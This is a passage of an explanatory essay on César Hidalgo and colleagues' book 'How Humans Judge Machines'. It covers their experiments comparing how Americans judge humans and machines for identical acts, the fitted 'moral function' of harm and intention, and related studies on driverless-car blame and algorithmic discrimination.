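# César Hidalgo on How People Judge the Moral Decisions of Machines

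## Who César Hidalgo is and how his experiments worked

César A. Hidalgo (born 1979) is a Chilean physicist who works mostly on economics. He helped found economic complexity, a field that estimates a country or region's productive knowledge from what it makes and trades, then uses the estimate to predict growth. He led the Collective Learning group at the MIT Media Lab from 2010 to 2019, according to Corvinus University's *CV* for him, then moved to France, where he held a chair at ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, until 2023. He is now a professor at the Toulouse School of Economics and directs the Center for Collective Learning, which has offices in Toulouse and Budapest, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Executive Certificate on Economic Complexity and Innovation Policy*, the page for a course he taught in May 2026. Hidalgo founded the Budapest office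 and keeps the EU-funded research chair there, but Johannes Wachs has headed the office since February 2026, according to Corvinus University's *New Director of the Center for Collective Learning (CCL) at Corvinus* (2026).

Hidalgo's work on machines and morality is a sideline in this career. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments in which 5,904 people in the United States judged short stories about a single act. Some read that a person had done it, others that a machine had. All five authors designed the experiments, Diana Orghian and Filipa de Almeida collected the answers, and Hidalgo analyzed the data and wrote the text. The MIT Press, which published the book, describes Orghian and de Almeida as social psychologists and Jordi Albo-Canals as a roboticist; the fifth author is Natalia Martin. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge ANITI's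 support for the book. Orghian wrote her doctorate on how people infer personality traits from behavior, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Diana Orghian* page. The book's method owes more to social psychology than to physics.

### One story, two actors

To learn whether people judge an act differently when a machine does it, researchers need to compare judgments of a machine and a human doing the same thing, not just ask people what they think of machines. If readers learn that a driverless car has hit a dog and rate the act as somewhat wrong, the rating might reflect their feelings about machines, dogs, or traffic. It is informative only when compared with the rating for a human driver who hit the same dog. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that scribes in Paris called the printing press demonic and that the Luddites fought the loom, but also that people have a troubled history with one another,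 so hostility to a machine proves little by itself.

Bertram Malle and colleagues had made a similar comparison in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In their story, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it toward one. Participants blamed the man for diverting the train and the robot for failing to. When Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found a slight effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A single story is also limited evidence. Hidalgo's book has 89 numbered scenarios, on topics including accidents, discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and misused flags, though 24 are variants of four stories about discrimination.

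In most of the stories, the machine acts, but in those about lost jobs, an employer replaces local staff with machines or with other workers, and participants judge the employer's decision. The experiments are therefore mainly about what philosophers call moral agency, the standing of someone who can tell right from wrong and answer for what they do. They don't address moral status, which concerns how others may treat a being or a thing.

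Hidalgo and colleagues call their approach "positive", meaning that it describes the world as it is, and contrast it with normative work on how the world should be. They measure how people judge machines and take no stand on how people should judge them. To explain why description comes first, they use the example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. Whether to welcome or resist that tendency is a normative question, but it deserves much effort only because experiments have found that the tendency exists. People can do harm by judging machines too harshly or too favorably. A diagnostic tool that errs less often than doctors may never reach patients if each of its errors causes an outcry, while a public too fond of machines may adopt harmful ones and notice late.

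A survey of how people judge machines doesn't establish how they should judge them. Manh-Tung Ho, who reviewed the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, took its findings to "clearly imply" that people should relax their habit of judging by intention if AI is to bring the greatest benefit. That may be sensible, but it needs a separate argument about what counts as a fair judgment.

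### Why stories and not robots

Hidalgo and colleagues had people read stories about machines instead of watching real robots. Real robots can do only a few things, and studies that use them tend to be small, whereas in a story an algorithm can order the evacuation of a town, and thousands of people can read about it. A story also lets the experimenter change one detail and hold the rest fixed. The researchers add that in the coming decades people will often meet robots through the news and social media, so reading about one is fairly realistic. They acknowledge that answers about imagined events may not carry over to real dealings with machines.

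The last of their reasons is now dated. The stories concern weak AI, which handles a narrow range of tasks such as driving or screening job applicants. The book doesn't cover strong AI, which could handle wholly new situations as a person can. It also came out before chatbots were in wide use. The chatbot in its opening pages is Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and shut down sixteen hours later, after users had got it to deny the Holocaust. Participants rated their familiarity with AI at a little over 3 on a scale from 1 (heard nothing about it) to 4 (heard a lot). They knew of AI, but few can have had a long conversation with a machine that explained itself or apologized. People who now have such conversations every day might judge the "algorithm" in a story more kindly or more harshly, but these data can't show which.

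### From recruitment to ratings

The team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid to do small tasks such as surveys. Participants had to be adults living in the United States who had completed at least 500 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 90 percent. These requirements keep out careless workers, but they also mean that everyone in the sample was a practiced survey-taker. Hidalgo and colleagues concede that in principle their results hold only for the people who took part, but they cite research in which Mechanical Turk samples represented the US population as well as commercial polling firms' samples did. Judging by the titles, that research dealt with political ideology and data quality, not automation, on which people who do piecework online could well have views that differ from other people's.

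Nationality is the more serious limit. The authors explicitly make no claims about people outside the United States, since moral judgments vary with time and culture. They also cite studies showing that the weight people give to intention differs between societies, which matters a good deal because the book's main claim is about intention. Ho expects Americans, whose society is more individualistic and libertarian, to be warier of government use of AI than people in East Asian countries with a more communitarian ethic, but this sample can't be used to test that guess.

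After giving consent, participants were randomly assigned to the human condition or the machine condition. People in the first group read only about human actors, and people in the second read only about robots, algorithms or AI systems. Each person got seven or eight scenarios, chosen at random except that nobody saw two versions of the same story. For example, someone who read about the tsunami evacuation that fails would not also read about the one that succeeds. Between 150 and 200 people rated each scenario in each condition.

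Random assignment makes people who love technology and people who hate it equally likely to land in either group. Keeping the groups separate also helps, because someone who had just rated a driver and then saw a driverless car in the same accident would guess the purpose of the experiment and might give similar answers to look consistent. The team compared the groups afterward and found no significant difference in age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education or political views. The comparison between the groups can be sound even if the sample is unrepresentative, but such a sample can't show how large the gap would be in the country as a whole.

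The survey also checked whether people were reading the questions. A paragraph about technology and jobs ended with an instruction to disregard the question, select the third option and write the word "algorithm". The team excluded everyone who failed this check before analyzing any data. General questions about AI came at the end so that they wouldn't influence the judgments. By then, reading seven or eight mostly unhappy stories had made more people in the machine condition say that AI worried them.

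For most scenarios the participants answered about ten questions on graded scales, and the book's argument relies mostly on three of them. One asked how harmful the act was, from "not harmful at all" to "extremely harmful", and another asked how intentional it was, with matching end points. The third asked how morally wrong or right it was. For the analysis, Hidalgo converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1 and called them perceived harm, perceived intention and wrongness. A wrongness of 0 means extremely right, 0.5 means neutral and 1 means extremely wrong, so 0.6 is mild disapproval. The book measures outcome by perceived harm, which is an opinion rather than a count of injuries, so two groups can rate the same damage differently.

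The other questions asked whether participants liked the actor, held it responsible, would hire or promote it, would replace it with a person or a machine, and would have done the same. Some of these suit a person better than a machine. Promoting an excavator to a position with more responsibilities is a strange idea, and imagining oneself in its place is stranger, so the wording may partly explain differences between how participants rated people and machines on those questions. The stories about surveillance and lost jobs came with different questions, about comfort, privacy and whether to ban the change, for example, so they do not have all three scores for harm, intention and wrongness.

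The charts in the book show the average answer in each condition with a 99 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 99 in 100 such ranges would contain the true average. When two ranges are far apart, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Hidalgo and colleagues also give p-values, but they agree with statisticians who object to using a fixed cut-off to decide which effects are real. They describe a p-value as the probability that the two answers are the same, which is a common mistake. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups actually judged alike. The mistake doesn't affect the charts, which also show how big each gap is. Asking ten questions about each of dozens of scenarios produces hundreds of comparisons, so a few gaps will look real by chance, and a small gap in a single story deserves little trust.

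### Five kinds of moral concern

A broken leg and a burned flag may both strike people as wrong, but for different reasons. To find out whether the kind of wrong affects how people judge machines, Hidalgo and his co-authors used five moral dimensions from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One story used to illustrate purity is about a family who cook and eat their dog after a car kills it in front of their house. Nobody sees them and they have injured no one, yet most readers feel that something is wrong. People also differ in how much each dimension matters to them. Someone who cares mainly about harm may excuse a soldier who deserts, while someone with a strong sense of loyalty may call the same soldier a traitor.

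The team measured the dimensions in a separate exercise on Mechanical Turk. People read a scenario and picked the four words that best described it, in order, from a list of twenty.

| Dimension | What it covers | Unfavorable words | Favorable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical or psychological injury | harmful, violent | caring, protective |
| Fairness | Bias in processes and procedures | unjust, discriminatory | fair, impartial |
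| Loyalty | Support for a group or country, or betrayal of it | disloyal, traitor | devoted, loyal |
| Authority | Disrespect toward elders or superiors, rule-breaking | disobedient, defiant | lawful, respectful |
| Purity | Religious sanctity, personal hygiene | indecent, obscene | decent, virtuous |

Each scenario's profile shows the share of chosen words that belong to each dimension, and a scenario can be part harm and part fairness. Favorable and unfavorable words count equally, so the profile shows which concerns a scenario raises, not whether people approved. Since each dimension has four of the twenty words, choosing at random would give each one 20 percent on average.

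### The excavator and the grave

In the book's first scenario, a driver digging up a site for a new building fails to notice a grave and digs through it. Human remains are found later. In the machine condition, an autonomous excavator replaces the driver, and the rest of the story is the same.

About 40 percent of the word choices for this story fell under purity, about 25 percent under fairness and about 20 percent under harm. Hidalgo and colleagues see a strong link with purity and milder links with fairness and harm, and they say that most cultures regard unearthing a dead body as sacrilege. But random picking would put 20 percent of the choices under each dimension, so only purity clearly stands out.

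Participants rated the machine's act as more harmful and more wrong than the driver's. They liked the driver better and were less inclined to promote the machine. The grave and the damage to it were the same in both versions, so the change of actor must have made the difference. Participants also saw more intention in the machine, which is odd for an accident and unusual in the book, where people mostly saw more in the human.

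But readers may have added their own assumptions to the story. A driver who overlooks an unmarked grave has had bad luck, whereas an autonomous excavator that overlooks one may seem badly designed to readers who assume it has sensors and should have been taught to stop. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest something similar about accidents in general, that people see misfortune when a human is involved and error when a machine is. In that case, the two groups were judging different failures described in the same words, and the harsher rating for the machine need not be prejudice. The questionnaire did not ask what participants thought the driver or the excavator should have been able to detect, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

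## Which acts were judged more harshly in machines and which in humans

Participants judged the autonomous excavator more harshly than the human driver, but in some other scenarios they judged the person more harshly. They were harsher on machines mainly in stories about accidents and failed gambles, and harsher on people mainly in stories about unfairness. Most of the differences were small.

### A gamble with a town

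In a scenario written by Hidalgo and colleagues, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician (in the human condition) or an algorithm (in the machine condition) is responsible for the town's safety and can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. Either way, 5,000 people survive on average. The scenario has three versions: the decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails, tries and succeeds, or takes the safe option.

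After the risky evacuation failed and many people died, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm, rated the politician's decision as less wrong and were more likely to say they would have done the same. They also rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful, though the same evacuation had failed in the same town. The politician's average wrongness score was below the neutral point of 0.5, indicating mild approval, while the algorithm's was above it, indicating disapproval.

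After the success, participants again liked the politician more than the machine, thought the decision more right and were keener to hire or promote the politician. They rated the two about equally on harm, wrongness and liking only after the safe choice to save half the town, though they saw more intention in the politician's decision. Versions about a forest fire threatening two towns and a hurricane threatening two cities produced similar results.

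Hidalgo and colleagues first suggest algorithm aversion, which fits the failed evacuation, where the algorithm seemed to err. It doesn't explain why the algorithm also got less credit than the politician for the successful evacuation, where it made no error, and a general dislike of algorithms should have shown up in the safe choice too. Their second explanation fits better. People may see a politician who tries to save everyone as a moral agent attempting to do the right thing, and an algorithm that does the same as a system with limited capacities. A good motive would excuse the politician after a failure and earn extra credit after a success. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought either decision-maker's reasons were, so this explanation is still a guess that fits the results.

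In a story about a central bank, a manager or an algorithm raises interest rates to head off inflation, then the stock market falls and unemployment rises. Participants again judged the algorithm more harshly, although nobody was physically injured. They were also harsher on the machine in two stories about policing, one in which an ambush on a drug cartel turns into a shoot-out among bystanders and one in which an innocent man dies because he resembles a terrorist.

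People don't always judge machines more harshly for physical harm. The book's appendix reports an experiment with 711 participants on a version of the runaway mine train story. When the lone miner was a stranger, participants blamed the repairman more than the robot, by 45 to 37 on a scale from 0 to 100, combining the cases where the train was diverted and those where it wasn't. In this story, unlike in the accidents, someone chooses who will die.

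### Drivers and driverless cars

Four of the book's scenarios involve a driver or a driverless car working for a supermarket chain. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the vehicle. In the other two, the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, goes out of control and injures a pedestrian or a dog on the sidewalk.

Participants excused the driver more than the driverless car in all four accidents. They liked the driver better, thought the driver's action less wrong and found it easier to say they would have done the same. They also rated the accidents as slightly more harmful when no human was driving, and this gap was widest for the pedestrian hit after the tree fell. As with the excavator, they saw slightly more intention in the machine.

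Other researchers have found the same leniency toward human drivers. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), a study of moral dilemmas in road accidents, participants generally judged a human driver's actions as more permissible than an autonomous vehicle's. One proposed explanation is that people can easily imagine themselves in the driver's place, facing the conflict of a split-second decision. This fits what participants in Hidalgo's experiments said they would have done themselves, though people may also say "I would have done the same" because they have already decided to forgive.

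In a well-known study that seems to show the opposite, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about crashes in which a car with two drivers, one human and one automated, kills a pedestrian. One drives while the other monitors and can intervene. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies but by less than 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. People seem to blame the machine less when a human is also involved. An automated main driver got a blame score of 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it had done exactly the same thing.

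Hidalgo and colleagues say the two sets of results need not conflict, because the accidents in their scenarios have outside causes, such as a falling tree, whereas the drivers in the other research make mistakes. But people don't appear to blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake when each drives alone, as they would if this difference explained the results. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the shared-control research by Awad, Levine and colleagues, included cars with a single driver, human or machine, who swerves needlessly and kills a pedestrian. Blame averaged 84.5 for the human and 80.6 for the machine, with overlapping margins of error.

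*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports a result that is even harder to reconcile with the book's explanation. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, a human or an automated car, driving alone, made the same mistakes. People blamed the automated car more overall. When the situation was complex, they blamed both kinds of driver less, but still blamed the machine more. For simple situations, the second study was inconclusive. High expectations of the machine's skill can't easily explain this, because participants thought the automated car was more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they think machines are worse drivers.

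Shared control is therefore a better explanation than outside causes. The book's scenarios put the human and the machine in separate stories, so readers who learn about a driverless car have no driver to blame, whereas Awad and Levine's key cases include one. The questions also differed, since Hidalgo's team asked about wrongness and harm, and Awad's team asked about blame and causal responsibility. An experiment that varied both the cause of the crash and the number of drivers would give stronger evidence than these comparisons.

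The evidence is mixed on whether people blame the driver or the automation more when the two share control of a car. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes research in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human supervising it, but *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people hold these drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. One expert interviewed for *'That's just weird'* (2025) thought that a victim's family might find a death caused by a machine easier to accept because there would be no "face to blame". Most of the experiments on cars that drive themselves without a human supervisor suggest that people are less forgiving than that.

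### Discrimination

The 24 discrimination scenarios cover hiring, college admissions, pay and policing. In half, an audit finds that a new manager, recruiter or police squad, human or automated, is biased against Hispanic, African American or Asian people. In the hiring story, the new manager or algorithm never selects candidates from one of these groups, even when they are as qualified as the others. In the other half, the audit finds that the replacement is fairer to the group than the previous system was.

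Participants judged biased people somewhat more harshly than biased machines. They saw the human's conduct as more intentional and more wrong, and held the human more responsible. In several stories they also thought it more harmful, though the victims had lost the same opportunities. The gap was widest in college admissions, when the applicants were African American or Hispanic. Hidalgo and colleagues call these patterns relatively weak, and participants still judged the algorithms harshly. The cases of bias scored above about 0.7 for both harm and wrongness.

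Humans also tended to get more credit for correcting bias. Participants were more willing to promote a human who had made a process fairer than an algorithm that had done the same. Their other judgments of the two differed little except in the policing scenario, where they judged the fairer human officers much more favorably than the fairer robots. That difference may have little to do with fairness, because the scenario puts a squad of police robots in a high-crime neighborhood, and a reader might object to this however well the robots behave.

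Participants preferred to replace a biased human with another human, even when they judged the biased human more harshly than a biased algorithm. Hidalgo and colleagues take this as more evidence of algorithm aversion. It is better evidence than the responses to the failed tsunami evacuation, because here people resisted the machine despite judging its conduct less harshly.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, similarly found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Their eight studies concerned discrimination against women in hiring, and the first story was based on the case of an Amazon algorithm that penalized résumés containing the names of women's colleges. The participants included Americans recruited online, a sample meant to resemble the UK population and employees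 of Norwegian technology firms. Participants also gave a company less credit when its algorithm, rather than its employees, had reduced gender inequality, which agrees with the book's results on promotion.

Bigman and colleagues argue that this is because people attribute less prejudice to an algorithm. Few people think a résumé scanner rejects a qualified woman because it dislikes women, as a person might. Participants were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm, possibly because they could then attribute a motive to a person.

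One of the same researchers later co-authored a contrary result. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. The poster's short abstract doesn't explain the reversal. The result challenges the explanation more directly than it challenges the finding about outrage, which is supported by eight studies and a similar but weaker pattern in Hidalgo's data.

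### The flag and the stolen lyrics

As with discrimination, people judged humans more harshly than machines for misusing a flag. In a story adapted from Haidt's work, a family discovers that their cleaner, or their cleaning robot, has wiped the bathroom floor with an old national flag and then thrown it away. Participants saw much more intention in the human cleaner's act and thought it more wrong. They also liked the human less than the robot, a rare result in the book, but still preferred having a human in the job.

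Three other stories about national symbols suggest that the subject matter wasn't decisive, since participants judged the human more harshly only when the act could hardly have been an accident. They thought it slightly worse for a human announcer than for an algorithm to interrupt the national anthem with a message about a badly parked car. When the announcer played the wrong anthem by mistake, they saw no such difference and liked the human more. When a demolition crew didn't notice a flag on a school and buried it in the rubble, they judged human workers and autonomous machines about equally.

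In the plagiarism story, a songwriter, either human or AI, has written dozens of songs for a record label, and a journalist finds that the lyrics contain lines taken from lesser-known artists. Participants judged the human slightly more harshly. They made no such distinction over an obscene comedy sketch about God and the devil or a performance in which naked actors urinate onstage. Hidalgo and colleagues think this is because plagiarism raises concerns about fairness, whereas the other two stories are about purity. The discrimination results make this plausible, but Hidalgo and colleagues also note that AI systems learn from large collections of examples and may reuse parts of them. A participant who knew this could have seen a copied line as a defect in the AI but as theft by the human songwriter.

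### Being watched

The surveillance stories produced no consistent preference for humans or machines. Participants preferred human observers to facial recognition for monitoring pupils in class and for checking student passes on public transportation. They were mostly indifferent in a shopping mall and at a hotel bar, although they thought the machines violated privacy more. In an airport, they mildly preferred cameras to security officers for tracking people. They disliked giving every citizen a score that affects credit and university admission, but they disliked it more when the scores came from a hotline for anonymous informers than when they came from AI and big data. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people are protective of children, expect some surveillance in commercial places and are wary of human observers backed by the state. The last explanation does not fit the student passes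 well, since a local government runs that scheme and participants still preferred human inspectors. For citizen scoring, Hidalgo and colleagues add that informers may act out of spite, which machines are not expected to do, and that people disapprove of informing on others. The two versions of that story differ in more than the actor, because asking neighbors to report one another is a different act from analyzing data.

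More recent experiments support the idea that people sometimes prefer machines because they suspect them of fewer hidden motives. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that put either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing ethical standards, such as rules on the treatment of workers, when breaking the rules could be profitable. In one experiment, with 396 students at an Australian university, those who read about the AI were more willing to buy the company's products. For milk, their willingness averaged 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.6 among those who read about a human. In another experiment, on banking, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.0 out of 7 and the human's at 4.4.

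Participants' preference between a human and an AI depended on the task. In the last of the five experiments, they directly compared the two, rating which would lead to more ethical outcomes on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 47 for applying existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be, so participants didn't favor the AI on average for either task.

The results from Nyilasy and colleagues agree with the book's findings on citizen scoring and Bigman's findings on prejudice, and they extend the comparison to students outside the United States. They don't overturn the findings on accidents, because the study asked about trust in someone doing a job, not about a harm already done. The AI in the study was also a fictional system called Evalu8, and people might suspect a real one of serving the company that sells it.

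### Losing a job

When local workers lost their jobs, participants objected less if technology replaced them than if other people did. In the first four scenarios, the alternative to machines was temporary foreign workers. Participants preferred machines most strongly for truck drivers, less strongly at a resort and a nuclear plant, and not at all at a school, where they strongly disliked both options. Six more scenarios, set in businesses from a law firm to a film studio, added three other ways of cutting costs. Among the human options, participants objected most to bringing in foreign workers and replacing older workers with younger ones, less to hiring a foreign contractor, and least to opening a branch abroad. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people may think it futile to compete with a machine, may be prejudiced against outsiders, may consider it exploitative to profit from lower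 wages, or may see automation as progress and cheap labor as a step backward. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but prejudice against foreigners doesn't explain the objection to younger workers, and dislike of low wages doesn't explain why a branch in a low-income country drew less opposition than foreign workers on temporary visas.

### Who was judging

Differences between participants were small compared with many of the differences between scenarios. Men rated the acts of humans and machines as less wrong than women did, and were more willing to replace people with machines. Participants with a college or graduate degree judged humans and machines more leniently than those with only a high school education. African American, Asian and Hispanic participants saw more intention in machines than white participants did. Such characteristics typically shifted a rating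 by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the shifts can add up. Hidalgo and colleagues estimate that a religious Hispanic man would, on average, attribute 0.16 more intention to a machine than a nonreligious white woman would. They calculated this by adding separate effects, not by comparing the two groups directly.

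## Are humans judged by intentions and machines by outcomes?

Participants tended to be harder on machines after accidents and harder on people after unfair treatment. Hidalgo and colleagues explain this pattern with two principles. The first is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". The second is that "people assign extreme intentions to humans and narrow intentions to machines", meaning that people rate human acts as either very intentional or barely intentional, but rate machine acts near the middle of the scale.

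The book illustrates the importance of intention with two stories about Bob and his colleague Alice, who is allergic to peanuts. In the first, Bob secretly stirs peanut butter into her soup, but she spills it and comes to no harm. In the second, he does not know about the allergy and brings her a peanut butter sandwich, which puts her in the hospital. Most people blame Bob in the first story, although Alice is harmed only in the second.

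The two principles describe different parts of a moral judgment. The first is about how much weight people give to harm and intention once they have assessed both. The second is about what people think the actor intended: a driver who hits a dog seems not to have meant it, while a driverless car seems to have meant it slightly. If only the second were true, people would apply the same standard to humans and machines but see different intentions in them.

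The evidence for the second principle is fairly good. Participants saw more intention in the human in most scenarios, but slightly more in the machine in seven accidents and mistakes (the book says six, then lists seven), including the excavator and all four car accidents. The machines' average scores therefore covered a narrower range over the same stories. It is less clear that the humans' scores form two separate groups, because that depends on which stories the researchers wrote. A collection with many accidents and many cases of discrimination will produce clusters of low and high scores. The middling scores for machines agree with other research, which *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarizes as showing that people attribute moderate moral agency to AI.

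In his review, Ho wrote that the book's most crucial finding is that people tend not to ascribe intention to AI and so judge it more by outcomes. This overstates the data, because people ascribed less intention to machines than to humans in most stories and more in some, but seldom ascribed none.

### The moral function

The first principle comes from a formula that the book calls a moral function:

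W = b1 × H + b2 × I + b3 × H × I + individual effects

W is wrongness, H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention, all on scales from 0 to 1. The three b's are weights, which a computer chooses to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the ratings people gave. The term that multiplies harm by intention allows each to matter more when the other is high. The individual effects adjust for participants who rate everything harshly or everything leniently. Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 responses and fitted the formula separately for human and machine actors. Without the individual effects, the weights were:

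| Actor | Harm (b1) | Intention (b2) | Harm × intention (b3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

Suppose people rate two acts at 0.8 for harm, but rate one at 0.2 for intention and the other at 0.9. For a human, the extra intention adds 0.7 × (−0.163 + 0.513 × 0.8), or about 0.17, to wrongness. The same calculation for a machine gives about 0.05. If two acts both seem accidental, with intention at 0.1, raising harm from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 × (0.182 + 0.513 × 0.1), or about 0.14, for a human and about 0.23 for a machine. Both results fit the first principle.

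People don't always give outcomes more weight when they judge machines. The term that multiplies harm by intention is larger for humans, so once intention passes about 0.78, extra harm counts more against a person than against a machine. When an act looks fully deliberate, people care about the outcome at least as much if a human did it as if a machine did. Elsewhere in the book, Hidalgo and colleagues write more precisely that people judge machines mainly by harm and humans by the interaction of harm and intention. They also call the shorter claim, that people judge humans by intentions and machines by outcomes, a simplification.

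### How much intention matters

Harm alone accounts for more than 40 percent of the variance in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, while intention alone accounts for 2 percent at most. Harm, intention and their product together account for 43 percent for machines and 48 percent for humans. By this measure, people judge both mostly by outcomes, and intention makes a modest difference that is larger in judgments of humans.

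A good reply to this objection is that intention makes a bad act worse but a good act better. A manager deserves more credit for making hiring fairer on purpose than by luck, and more blame for making it less fair on purpose. The book has stories of both kinds, so when a formula uses intention alone to predict wrongness, the two effects partly cancel. The negative weights on intention in the table fit this explanation. They mean that more intention lowers the wrongness score when harm is below about 0.32 for humans or 0.55 for machines, and raises it when harm is above that.

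If the reply is right, intention should matter much more in a set of stories that are all bad. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) used such a set, though for a different purpose, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. They gave 625 people in the UK nine stories, eight of them from the book. The actor in every story was Alice, described either as a human or as one of four kinds of machine. This time the weight on intention was positive for both, 0.372 for humans and 0.216 for machines.

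The next table compares the two sets of results at a harm of 0.4 and an intention of 0.2, the median ratings in the UK experiment. Each figure is the rate at which wrongness increases with harm or intention at that point.

| Data | Actor | Effect of harm | Effect of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Human | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Book | Machine | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| UK experiment | Human | 0.25 | 0.46 |
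| UK experiment | Machine | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the UK experiment, people gave intention more weight than harm when judging humans, and harm more weight than intention when judging machines. This supports the first principle better than any of the book's own figures, where harm dominates for both. But intention still mattered a good deal in judgments of machines. The formula also accounted for only 27 percent of the variance in judgments of machines, compared with 51 percent for humans, so harm and intention together don't explain most of why people rated one machine's act as worse than another's.

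Ho praised the book's charts, its systematic comparison of humans and machines, and its "moral space" of harm, intention and wrongness, which he expected other researchers to build on. His main criticism was that the book pays too little attention to differences between cultures. The UK experiment also slightly addresses this criticism, since its results suggest that the pattern isn't unique to Americans. But Ho had East Asian societies in mind, and results from Britain are weak evidence about them.

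To find out why people use different standards, Zhang and colleagues varied how they described the machine's agency (its ability to plan and act) and its experience (its ability to feel). When they described the machine as having more agency, participants judged it more as they judged the human, giving less weight to harm and more to intention at typical ratings. The average gap between the human and machine formulas shrank from about 0.07 to 0.03. Describing the machine as able to feel made no reliable difference. The researchers calculated the gap after dropping the weights that were not statistically reliable, which can make a difference look clearer than it is. Still, the result suggests that the first principle depends partly on how capable of planning an actor seems, so it may apply better to an excavator than to a machine that people believe can think ahead.

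### A "heroic assumption"

Hidalgo and colleagues say that their formula relies on a "heroic assumption", one that even the people using it would consider untrue. The problem is that the ratings of harm and intention themselves change depending on whether the actor is a human or a machine.

Suppose a typical reader rates the harm of a failed evacuation at 0.6 when a politician ordered it and at 0.8 when an algorithm did. The formula then compares a human and a machine "at the same level of harm" by matching typical readers of the algorithm story with unusually severe readers of the politician story. Random assignment made the two groups alike overall, but not these subgroups. The individual effects account for a reader's general severity but not for a strong reaction to one particular story.

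Participants may also rate an act as more harmful because they have already decided it was wrong, in which case the formula partly predicts wrongness from itself. Stories that score high on intention are often about discrimination, while those that score low are often about accidents, so the apparent effect of intention could partly be an effect of reading about unfairness.

The formula is still useful as a summary of how the ratings relate to one another, which differs between humans and machines. To show that intention or harm causes the difference, researchers would have to vary the intention and harm described in the story, instead of asking readers how much of each they see.

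### Success without credit

The book's disaster stories vary the outcome, and an algorithm that saved a whole town got less credit than a politician who did the same. If people judged machines by outcomes, the algorithm should have got at least as much.

The moral function can explain some of this. Participants thought the politician's successful decision was more intentional than the algorithm's, and intention improves the rating of an act that does little harm. But the effect is small. At a harm of 0.1, raising intention by 0.2 lowers a human's wrongness score by about 0.02.

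In a slide presentation on the book, Hidalgo and colleagues add another finding, that people take a machine's successes and improvements more for granted than a person's. This fits the evacuation story and the stories in which an algorithm made a process fairer but participants were less willing to promote it than a human. But it is hard to reconcile with the first principle, because someone who judges by outcomes should count good outcomes too. The principle fits these findings better if it covers only harm, with people holding a bad result against a machine more than against a person who seems to have meant well.

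### The mine train again

Hidalgo and colleagues say the first principle also explains why people prefer machines to be utilitarian, that is, to choose whatever does the most good overall. The evidence for this preference comes largely from the mine train experiment by Malle and colleagues. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer participants in that experiment thought it wrong for the robot to sacrifice the one miner than thought it wrong for the man to do so.

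The book's larger repeat of this study did not reproduce its result. When the lone miner was a stranger, 31 percent of participants said the repairman was wrong to divert the train and 31 percent said he was wrong not to. For the robot, 21 percent condemned diverting the train and 27 percent condemned doing nothing. That difference would fit a preference for utilitarian robots, but it is not statistically significant. Participants, however, assigned more blame for diverting the train (45 out of 100 across both actors) than for doing nothing (37), with no sign that the robot was an exception.

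A clear difference appeared only when the researchers made the lone miner the repairman's father or, in the robot's case, the person who had built it. In this version, 39 percent condemned the man for diverting the train and 20 percent for not diverting it, while the figures for the robot still did not differ significantly. This looks like a judgment about what a son owes his father, because the number of lives at stake had not changed and a robot does not have the same relationship with its builder.

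In the repeat, each participant judged both the man and the robot, so a wish to be consistent may have hidden a real difference. Results from other attempts also conflict. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, replicated the original asymmetry in blame in three studies, but *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes research by Komatsu and colleagues that found no difference between the actors.

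Even if people want robots to be more utilitarian in the mine, they may not want this in general. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports a series of experiments on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident, although the second robot saved more lives. So the first principle's supposed ability to explain why people prefer utilitarian machines is weak support for it, since that preference is unreliable and barely appears in the book's own data.

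### Guilty minds

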